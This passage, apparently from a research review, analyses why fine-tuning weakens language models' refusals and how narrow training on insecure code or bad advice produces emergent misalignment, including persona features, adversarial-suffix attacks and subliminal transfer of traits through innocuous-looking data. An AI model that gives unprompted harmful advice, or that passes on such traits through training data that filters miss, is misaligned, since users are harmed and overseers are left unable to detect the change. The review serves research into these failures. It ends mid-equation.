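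*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) found that training on small harmless datasets can weaken safety considerably, and that some examples do far more damage than others. Training on 100 selected examples raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples, according to a summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026).

If a minority of examples causes most of the weakening, removing them should prevent most of it. Reddy and colleagues tested this on Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset with 939,343 examples, by removing the fifth that their gradient measure linked most closely to unsafe answers. They trained three small models on the rest and attacked them with harmful requests followed by a computer-optimised string of characters. Compared with training on the full dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 47.7%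 to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the same share of examples according to a language model's judgement of their content made almost no difference. The gradient measure therefore detects something that judging the content misses, but removing the examples it identified prevented only a minority of the successful attacks.

Guo and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training only on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. They picked these using two published ranking methods and compared them with a random 100. The table shows harmful compliance rates (%) after full fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the first model's rate was 6.2% and the others' rates were zero.

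| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Random | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing low-conflict examples instead of random ones reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, by up to 28.8 points, but each time more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded. In the sixth, the low-conflict examples did more damage. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much safety a model loses but is not necessary for the loss.

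That conclusion depends on the rankings being accurate, and other evidence suggests they are not. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two methods by training separate models on five groups of 1,000 examples, from the supposedly riskiest to the safest. Harmful compliance fell steadily across the groups in only one of 12 tests. In another, the "safest" group produced a rate of 15.6% and the "riskiest" 3.5%. Some of the low-conflict examples in the table may therefore have been quite damaging.

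With the better version of a new ranking by Wang and colleagues, the riskiest groups of examples produced rates between 30% and 80%, and the safest groups never exceeded 5%. The training method was the same for all groups, so the examples clearly mattered. But these runs used LoRA at a moderate learning rate, and it is unclear whether the safest examples would still be safe with the full fine-tuning that Guo and colleagues used. That training was harsh enough to cut the released Llama model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples.

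### Similarity to the safety training data

Whether refusals survive fine-tuning may depend on the original safety data as well as the new examples. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that when a model learns refusals from a narrow set of examples, training it on a task similar to those examples easily overwrites those refusals. They therefore predict that refusals will last longer if the safety data differs from the new task.

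To test this, the researchers needed to control the safety training, so they started with Llama 2 models that had only been pretrained. They taught these models to follow instructions and added safety examples that were either chosen at random or selected because their activations were similar or dissimilar to those of the later task's data. Then they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning for models trained with 5,000 safety examples.

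| Model and task | Similar | Random | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

Dissimilar safety data always gave the lowest rate of harmful answers, but the differences are small compared with the overall rise after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the 7B models gave harmful answers only about 7% of the time. The largest gap, 10.3 points in the last row, may partly predate the fine-tuning, because the 13B models with similar safety data started at 16.7% on average and those with dissimilar data at 10.3%.

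The random column also counts against the explanation. Random examples should fall between the other two, but on Alpaca they did worse than similar ones in three of four comparisons, counting the tests with only 1,000 safety examples. The amount of safety data had a larger effect. For the 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, all 7,700 available safety examples gave a rate of 32.3%, better than any selection of 5,000. Similarity probably has some influence, but it can't be the main reason refusals weaken.

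### The curvature argument

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask how a task with no initial conflict could still damage refusals. For a small change Δθ to the weights, the resulting loss of safety is approximately

$$\Delta U \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

Δ*U* is the KL divergence from the base model on safety-related prompts, and *F* is the Fisher information matrix, the same kind of sensitivity matrix as in SAFE-DRIFT. If only a few directions in *F* are sensitive, an unrelated update should nearly always barely move the weights along them. In a model with a billion weights and ten sensitive directions, an average of one hundred-millionth of a random update's squared length lies along those directions. This fits the earlier finding that random updates hardly affected Tiny Aya's refusals.

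But training doesn't follow a straight line. Let *g* be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, and *H* the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. If a developer trains by gradient descent in very small steps, the weights after time *t* (roughly the number of steps times the learning rate) have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

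The first term is the initial direction of travel. Even if it misses all the sensitive directions, the second term may not.

An example with two weights shows this. Suppose *x* has no effect on refusals, *y* has a strong effect, and both start at 0. Let the new task's loss be −*x* − *xy*. While *x* is 0, changing *y* does not affect the loss, so the first training step changes only *x*. Once *x* is positive, increasing *y* also reduces the loss, so training starts to change *y* too. After a short training time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about *t*²/2.

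If the loss of safety is 50*y*², it grows as 12.5*t*⁴, because the sensitive weight moves with the square of time and the loss grows with the square of that movement. Doubling *t* from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the loss 16 times as large, raising it from 0.00125 to 0.02. This is the fourth-power growth in Springer and colleagues' main result. A model could therefore pass a safety test early in training and deteriorate quickly soon afterwards.

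The argument holds only under three conditions. Safety must depend on a few highly sensitive directions, the first update must have almost no component along them, and the curvature of the new task's loss must bend the training path towards them. The third condition depends on the model and task, and gradient descent does not guarantee it. In the example, *y* would never move without the *xy* term. The damage is "structurally inevitable", in the paper's words, only where all three conditions hold. The derivation also assumes smooth losses, very small steps and a short training time, and its simplest form assumes that the base model's safety behaviour is already optimal.

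The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. Its last step subtracts an error term that can be as large as a constant times *t*³. When *t* is small, *t*³ is much larger than *t*⁴ (100 times larger at *t* = 0.01), so the stated lower bound could be negative and therefore uninformative. The law holds in the two-weight example, which has no such error term, but a general proof needs a further assumption to control it. If the sensitive directions also rotate during training, the curvature effect must be stronger than the rotation for the law to hold. The growth rate is therefore a plausible hypothesis that still needs to be measured.

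Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature effect itself because it would take too much computing. They confirmed that a few directions dominate *F*, and tested whether a finished weight update overlaps with those directions more when the model has become more harmful. With full fine-tuning it generally did, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. They suggest that LoRA's intruder dimensions may make the original sensitive directions a poor guide. Training on some tasks did no harm. After LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before.

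### Drift during training

Wang and colleagues tracked how the weights of three models changed during LoRA training on two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They had first trained a copy of each model on unsafe answers and called the resulting change in its weights the danger direction. They built a safety direction in a similar way from preference training on safe answers. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while the models' safety scores fell.

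This shows that harmless and harmful training change some of the same things, but those things may not be specific to harm. Both teach a model to answer directly in the style of a dataset, which would produce some overlap even if refusals were unaffected. Comparing them with a third direction, taken from a harmless dataset that leaves refusals intact, would show how much of the drift comes from ordinary supervised training.

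The timing also differs from what the curvature argument predicts. If curvature alone pushed the weights towards danger, they should move slowly at first and then speed up. In Qwen3-8B, training on Dolly moved them fastest at first. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 in this phase, and dropped below 1 later, after the drift had slowed. That looks more like a model that withstands a certain amount of change and then fails. This does not decisively refute the argument, because a danger direction is not the same as a sensitive direction of *F*, and the runs used LoRA with a standard optimiser instead of plain gradient descent.

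### Recognising harm without refusing

According to Guo and colleagues, a fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They call this a routing failure. It resembles the wrapper account of lost abilities, in that training has covered up the refusal behaviour.

Their most direct evidence comes from applying the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which approximates what the model would output if it stopped there. At the position of the first answer token, they compared the scores of the top refusal word and the top compliant word. In the safety-trained model, the refusal word scored higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal word's score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliant word's score rose earlier and further, so the compliant word finished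 ahead.

The researchers then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with those of the safety-trained model, one layer at a time. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal words over compliant ones. This is weaker evidence about where the damage occurred than it sounds. The model computes its first word almost directly from the final layer's activations, so replacing them comes close to copying the safety-trained model's answer, and the result would be much the same wherever the damage had occurred.

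Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in a model trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. These results would be more convincing with a comparison model that had never had safety training, since ten examples might be enough to teach a capable model to refuse from scratch.

Fine-tuning also affected how sensitive refusals were to changes in the model's weights. This sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one of the final layer's MLP matrices, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. But the measure depends on the gradient of the refusal's probability, which is close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse and grows as that certainty falls. Any loss of refusals would therefore raise sensitivity somewhat, whatever caused it, although this doesn't explain why sensitivity fell in the middle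 layers at the same time. Guo and colleagues also found that safety training had made refusals roughly 100 times less sensitive to weight changes. This fits poorly with the curvature argument, which needs the safety-trained model to be highly sensitive in a few directions.

Experiments that copy weights between models suggest a different location for refusal behaviour. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of two safety-trained models into counterparts without that training. They tested the resulting models on requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. In the first pair, copying all the MLP weights made the counterpart refuse 19 of 30 requests on one benchmark, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 5. Layers 8 to 11 were the most useful block in every search over blocks of four MLP layers,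 in networks of 28 and 32 layers. Copying the last five layers whole produced 4 refusals out of 30 in the first pair and none in the second.

If safety training worked mainly by changing the last layers, copying those layers should have transferred more refusals. The two findings are consistent if the middle layers produce a refusal signal and the last layers determine whether it outweighs the model's tendency to comply. The last layers would then be unable to produce refusals without the signal, but changing them could still make the model comply when the signal is present.

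### The refusal direction

Other researchers look for the refusal signal in the activations. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction strongly controls refusal in each model they studied. According to Zong and colleagues' summary, removing this direction from the activations suppressed refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Later work found several such directions, which together form a cone. The strength of the signal is the projection *r*·*h*, where *r* is a refusal direction of length 1 and *h* is the activation vector for a request.

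Suppose a model refuses when this projection exceeds 2, and a request for malware has a projection of 3. Fine-tuning could make the model comply by lowering the projection to 1, so that the request no longer looks like one to refuse. It could also cause a routing failure by leaving the projection at 3 but changing the later layers so that they require 4 to trigger a refusal. Finally, the direction that controls refusal could rotate, so that measurements along the old *r* no longer capture what the model uses.

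*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) measured several of these changes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As training went on, harmful requests produced weaker projections onto the base model's refusal directions, and the directions themselves moved. A growing share of each change to the activations also lay along the refusal directions, which the paper calls interference. Harmful compliance rose at the same time. But the model was trained on ten harmful examples, which train it directly to suppress refusal. Guo and colleagues found that a refusal signal survived Alpaca training, which suggests that harmless data sometimes works differently.

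### Learning rates and prompt templates

A more practical explanation is poor training. Kim and colleagues, cited by Guo and colleagues, argued in 2025 that overly aggressive training settings cause much of the damage. Settings mattered in the earlier Llama-2 experiments on Alpaca, and Guo and colleagues found large differences between training methods. The released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a harmful compliance rate of 75.4% after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, but only 2.4% with LoRA. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an optimiser that favours weights where small changes have little effect cut the rate from 63.6% to 32.7%.

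Neither remedy was enough with more data. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA version of Llama was at 44.8%, and Qwen did no better with the special optimiser than with the ordinary one. Low learning rates don't guarantee safety either. When Wang and colleagues tracked the weights, they used a rate of 0.000005, a twentieth of what Hugging Face recommends for adapters, and safety still declined in every combination of model and dataset. However, those runs made ten passes through 5,000 examples in batches of eight, or about 6,250 updates, so the total change to the weights was not necessarily small.

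*DataRx* (2026) found that Mistral became substantially less safe when fine-tuned on narrow tasks, even at a conservative learning rate of 0.00002. The higher rate it tested generally gave better accuracy on the new task, so developers have a reason to choose it. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used low rates on models that already had strong safety training. Poor settings clearly make the problem worse, but these results suggest that good settings would not remove it.

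The prompt template, the fixed text around each request, also affects refusals. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included mathematics problems and medical consultations. Harmful answers increased much less when the researchers trained without a safety instruction in the prompt and added one only for testing. Adding an instruction doesn't change the weights, so at least part of the ability to refuse must have survived fine-tuning and could be restored by the right prompt. This supports the idea that fine-tuned models often still recognise harm, and it shows that a measured loss of safety depends on the prompt as well as the model.

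### Separating the explanations

Several of these explanations describe the same process at different levels. Training examples determine how the weights change, which affects how the layers respond to a harmful request, and the effect first appears in the opening words of the answer. The shallow-training and routing accounts fit together especially well, because Guo and colleagues measured refusal and compliant words at the answer's first token. A habit of helping straight away, learned from harmless data, could outweigh the refusal signal there. The same weight changes could also affect persona directions, which concern the character a model adopts.

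Gradient conflict and curvature lead to different predictions about the very start of training. With conflict, the weights move in the sensitive directions from the first step, by a distance proportional to training time, so the loss of safety grows with the square of training time. With curvature alone, it grows with the fourth power. Doubling a short training time should therefore multiply the loss of safety by 4 with conflict and by 16 with curvature alone.

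A researcher could check this by training with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, saving the model every few steps, and measuring each saved model's KL divergence from the base model on harmful requests. The harmful compliance rate would be too crude a measure, because it can stay at zero while the probability of refusing falls from 99.9% to 90%. Running the test on both high-conflict and low-conflict data would show whether curvature becomes the main cause of the change when conflict is absent.

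A researcher could use the same saved models to find where refusals fail, by restoring the base model's weights in only the middle layers of each model, then in only the last layers, and measuring refusals both times. If the routing account is right, restoring the last layers should bring back most refusals, and restoring the middle layers should bring back few. If harmful requests no longer produce a strong refusal signal, the reverse should happen. Undoing any of the training brings the model closer to its base, so the researcher would also undo an equally large part of the update elsewhere in the network as a control.

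## When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Besides removing a model's refusals, fine-tuning can make a model give harmful advice that nobody asked for. For example, when a user says they are bored or need money quickly, the model might recommend something dangerous or illegal. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, and appears on subjects the examples never mentioned.

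The term "emergent misalignment" needs limits, because a model trained on bad medical advice will obviously give more bad medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training subject, and the model hasn't simply become less capable.

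### The insecure code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the first clear case in *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They released an early version in February 2025 and published the final one in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for ordinary code, each paired with code containing a security flaw. They removed comments and checked variable names so that nothing in the examples openly referred to security.

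They then asked the model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so nonsense did not count. The rate was lower on 48 further questions that the researchers had registered in advance. Most of the other models they tested had rates of about 3% or less on those questions. GPT-4.1, which they added later, did much worse on them than GPT-4o.

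In the most informative control, the assistant's code stayed the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't cause the effect, and the context in which the assistant supplies it must matter.

The referees, whose reports *Nature* published, disagreed about why. One thought that training in effect strengthens whatever motives would lead to an answer. Slipping a flaw into ordinary code might require malice, but supplying one to someone who asked for it does not. Another referee thought the mention of a class might just be a strong cue that overrides the broader change, in which case the misbehaviour might still appear with some other cue. That possibility deserves testing, because later work summarised by Domingues and colleagues found that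 some interventions only hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

### How it differs from lost refusals

The same referee objected that the result was unsurprising because Arditi and colleagues had already found the refusal direction, so a narrow dataset could plausibly disable refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusals concern harmful requests, whereas their models gave harmful answers to innocent ones. They had also trained "jailbroken" models to comply with harmful requests, and these behaved very differently from the insecure code models.

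Models without safety training provide further evidence that lost refusals can't be the whole explanation for broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning, a few specific problems gave it a misalignment score of 7%, but it was not broadly misaligned. After supervised training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did.

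Domingues and colleagues measured both kinds of change in eight open models. They trained each one with LoRA on 13 datasets of mostly bad answers, then tested it for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. If *r* is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 50% to 70% is a shift of 0.4, because 20 points is 40% of the 50 points by which the result could have worsened. The table shows averages over the datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

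| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Refusals | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Refusal rates barely changed, and in three models they rose. This doesn't mean the models stayed safe when users asked for harmful things, since Ministral's shift on dangerous content alone was 0.643. Much of the damage may have come from harmful answers replacing harmless ones.

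The two newest models changed least, but it is too early to say that newer models resist emergent misalignment. Three quarters of Qwen3.8's layers use a mechanism other than ordinary attention, which the adapters did not modify, so LoRA may have had less effect on the model. Each result also comes from one training run. Ministral, which changed most, lost 6.7 points on capability tests, and that loss may account for part of its shift.

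### Bad advice and very small adapters

Insecure code was poorly suited to further research because even the open model it affected most, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. In 2025 Turner and colleagues instead built three text datasets, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Each example pairs an innocent question with a harmful answer. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on this kind of data could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

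Turner and colleagues also found that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, attached to one matrix, could cause emergent misalignment. Training it on financial advice made 21.5% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers misaligned, although this took a higher learning rate and a larger scaling factor. Such an adapter can only add multiples of one vector to that matrix's output, so it can't store separate rules about money, politics and relationships. Most of what the model needs to misbehave on all these subjects must already be in the base model.

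Many kinds of bad advice can cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues wrote questions in eight areas, from health to car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the correct answers did not misalign it, but training it on wrong answers from any one of the areas did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

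Misalignment can also appear when only some of the training examples are bad. In mixtures of good and bad answers, it appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only when 75% of the code answers were bad. Reinforcement learning can cause misalignment too. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers, and the model became misaligned without seeing any written examples of them. Because rewards carry little information, this again suggests that the training draws on something the model has already learned.

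### The persona account

Wang and colleagues attribute the broad effects of narrow training to characters, or personas, that a model learns in pretraining. Pretraining text includes villains, con artists and sarcastic commentators, and a model has to represent them to predict what they will say next. Training on bad advice strengthens these representations because they make bad advice more likely. But the characters also behave badly in many other ways, so the model's behaviour changes on other subjects.

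A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model's answers are a mixture from two characters, a helpful assistant with weight 0.999 and a malicious one with weight 0.001. Asked for ordinary code, the assistant writes something insecure 5% of the time and the malicious character 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds on the malicious character:

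$$\frac{w'_{\text{bad}}}{w'_{\text{good}}} = \frac{w_{\text{bad}}}{w_{\text{good}}} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05}$$

The odds grow 18-fold with each example, so after three examples the malicious character's weight rises from 0.001 to about 0.85. If the user wants insecure code for a class, both characters supply it equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the weights don't change. This matches the result of the control experiment.

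However, fine-tuning differs from Bayesian updating because gradient descent can also teach the helpful character to write insecure code without changing the mixture of characters. If the Bayesian calculation were a complete description, 6,000 examples would have made nearly all of GPT-4o's answers malicious, but only a fifth were.

To look for personas in the activations, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then tested these by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the activations *h* while the model runs:

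$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. One of the strongest features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. In the health and code mixtures, the feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests.

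The reasoning models provided more direct evidence. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice, o3-mini sometimes referred in its written reasoning to another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. It did so much more often than versions rewarded for good advice.

### Testing the persona account in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of this work on four open models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with less than 1% for good advice on the same subjects. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation grew, while those for refusals and for the assistant's identity shrank.

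Steering with one feature made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. A large enough push in any direction might disturb a model, so the researchers also steered three of the models with features chosen at random from those that had changed most. On average, these produced coherent misaligned answers 0.2% of the time or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the features picked for their meaning, though only a fifth of the features picked for their meaning worked at all.

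Strengthening a feature shows that it can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works through it. Weakening the feature in a misaligned model is a better test of this, and the results were mixed. Weakening one feature in Gemma 2 brought misalignment down to about 1% for all three kinds of advice. But weakening the features that had most strongly misaligned Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably repair the models. How much a feature grew during fine-tuning was also a poor predictor of what steering with it would do. Fine-tuning probably acts through several features, and those with the strongest steering effects may not be the most important.

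If the characters come from pretraining, fine-tuning on text about them might be enough to make a model act like them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model made from them did, even in other models.

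Either the question-and-answer form or the phrasing of machine-written text could explain this difference. A story about a villain may teach a model how villains talk without changing how it answers as an assistant. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the form. The researchers trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so machine phrasing isn't necessary for it. But the most upvoted answers also caused some, which is hard to explain by the model adopting a malicious character.

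### Narrow and general solutions

According to the persona account, fine-tuning may strengthen a persona, but a model could also fit the training data by learning to give bad medical advice and changing nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why models don't normally learn this narrow solution.

Their approach relies on finding a direction for misalignment in the activations. In their earlier paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues found such a direction in Qwen2.5-14B after training it on bad medical advice. At each of the 48 layers, they subtracted the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to the ordinary chat model made it misaligned. They also found that fine-tunes on different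 datasets converge on the same general direction.

They could also produce the narrow solution, but only by adding a penalty. A training loss of this kind has the form

$$L = L_{\text{bad advice}} + \lambda D_{\text{other}}$$

where *D* is the KL divergence from the base model's answers on other subjects and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can then learn the bad advice only if it leaves its other answers mostly unchanged. Since this works, the model is evidently capable of separating bad medical advice from general misbehaviour.

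Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions and found that the general one reached a lower loss on the training data, was more efficient, and withstood random disturbance better. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

A small example shows why a general solution can be cheaper. Suppose a model's tendency to give a bad answer depends on two features. One has the value 3 for every request, and the other has the value 1 for medical requests and 0 for the rest. Training has to raise the score of bad answers by 10 on medical requests:

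$$3w_1 + w_2 = 10$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value, so starting from zero it arrives at *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 1. This also raises the score by 9 on every other request. The narrow solution, *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 10, fits the medical data equally well, but the sum of its squared weights is 100 instead of 10. A penalty for changing other answers would push *w*₁ back to zero and lead training to the narrow solution.

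In this example, training produces the general solution because the shared feature is already strong. On the persona account, it is strong because a model trained on a lot of fiction and argument would have a well-developed representation of bad characters. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since the persona account describes what the shared feature is and the other explains why training uses it.

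Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of the solution it had settled into. Misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell, and any run that was much better aligned than another had also fitted the data less well. This supports the view that the general solution is the default, though the runs all shared a starting point and dataset. A fine-tuned model with little misalignment may therefore just have learned less from the bad examples.

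Different datasets produce different kinds of misbehaviour, so a single general direction can't fully explain the changes. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often talked about gaining control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight original questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one type of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20. Perhaps the general direction determines roughly how badly a model behaves, while features more specific to the data determine the kind of misbehaviour.

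### Answer length and other surface features

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, argue that some of the evidence reflects superficial properties of the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first phase made the model misaligned, as expected. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it then stayed aligned even when trained on the risky advice again.

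The safe answers behind this apparently quick and lasting repair were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model a second time. They also looked for the sudden turn in the LoRA weights that Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw occasional spikes, but these did not coincide with changes in behaviour.

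The finding casts some doubt on other reports of easy recovery. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in their insecure code model to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and nearly eliminated it with correct health advice. Rao and colleagues did not test that model or those datasets, so they have not shown that length was responsible for its recovery. But anyone who claims that a few good examples can repair a model should check that the good and bad answers have similar lengths.

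Measurements of emergent misalignment are also fragile. Studies cited by Domingues and colleagues found that the measured rate depends on the answer format, the judge model and the thresholds. In their own experiments, models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on average on the eight original questions, even though discrimination had increased. Repeating only the original test would have missed this change. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more readily when training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure and leave room for a coherent harmful answer.

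The basic effect holds despite this objection. Rao and colleagues reproduced the initial misalignment themselves, though they describe it as brittle. Answer length can't explain the result of the original control experiment, because the assistant's code was the same in both datasets. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject doesn't cause the problem by itself either. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed. The objection is stronger against claims about precise rates, sudden onset and easy repair.

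### Broad effects from harmless data

If training favours general solutions, it should do so for harmless examples as well. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley and other researchers, includes a case that Marcus describes in *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*. A model fine-tuned on outdated bird names began to present facts as if it were the 19th century. For example, it treated the electrical telegraph as a recent invention.

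A filter for harmful content would remove nothing from a list of old bird names, because nothing in it is malicious or dangerous. Both accounts can explain the result. Old names appear mostly in old books, so a shift towards the style and beliefs of that period makes the names more likely. The narrow solution would be to use old names for birds and modern language for everything else, but this requires the model to separate the names from the style and beliefs that usually accompany them in its pretraining data.

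The model became old-fashioned, not malicious, so this isn't emergent misalignment. But it means that a developer can't predict a dataset's side effects by looking only for bad examples. A company that fine-tuned a model on its archive of 1950s letters to get their formal tone might also get the period's views on women at work. That is a guess based on one striking example, and it is unclear how often ordinary datasets have such strong associations.

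Training on ordinary, harmless text written by people can have milder effects. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of such training. The incoherence suggests that some of the effect was general disruption rather than a change of character.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) changed a model's behaviour using training data that, unlike the data in the bird example, seems to give a careful reader no clue to the change. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student was a fresh copy of the same base model, without the instruction about owls. After fine-tuning, it named owls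 as its favourite animal much more often than before.

The same thing happened with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Misalignment could also pass from teacher to student. In one experiment, the researchers trained a student on reasoning written by a model fine-tuned on insecure code, keeping only reasoning that was correct and appeared harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Neither the researchers who read the data nor a language model instructed to look for hidden traits could reliably detect them.

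The effect usually did not occur when the teacher and student had different base models. For example, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. This suggests that the signal depends on how a particular model's weights connect one behaviour to another, rather than on a hidden meaning in the numbers that any capable model might pick up.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, one small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The main idea fits in a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small weight changes into changes in the output on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A gradient step that reduces the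 squared difference changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where η is a small positive number. How far this moves the student in the teacher's direction is

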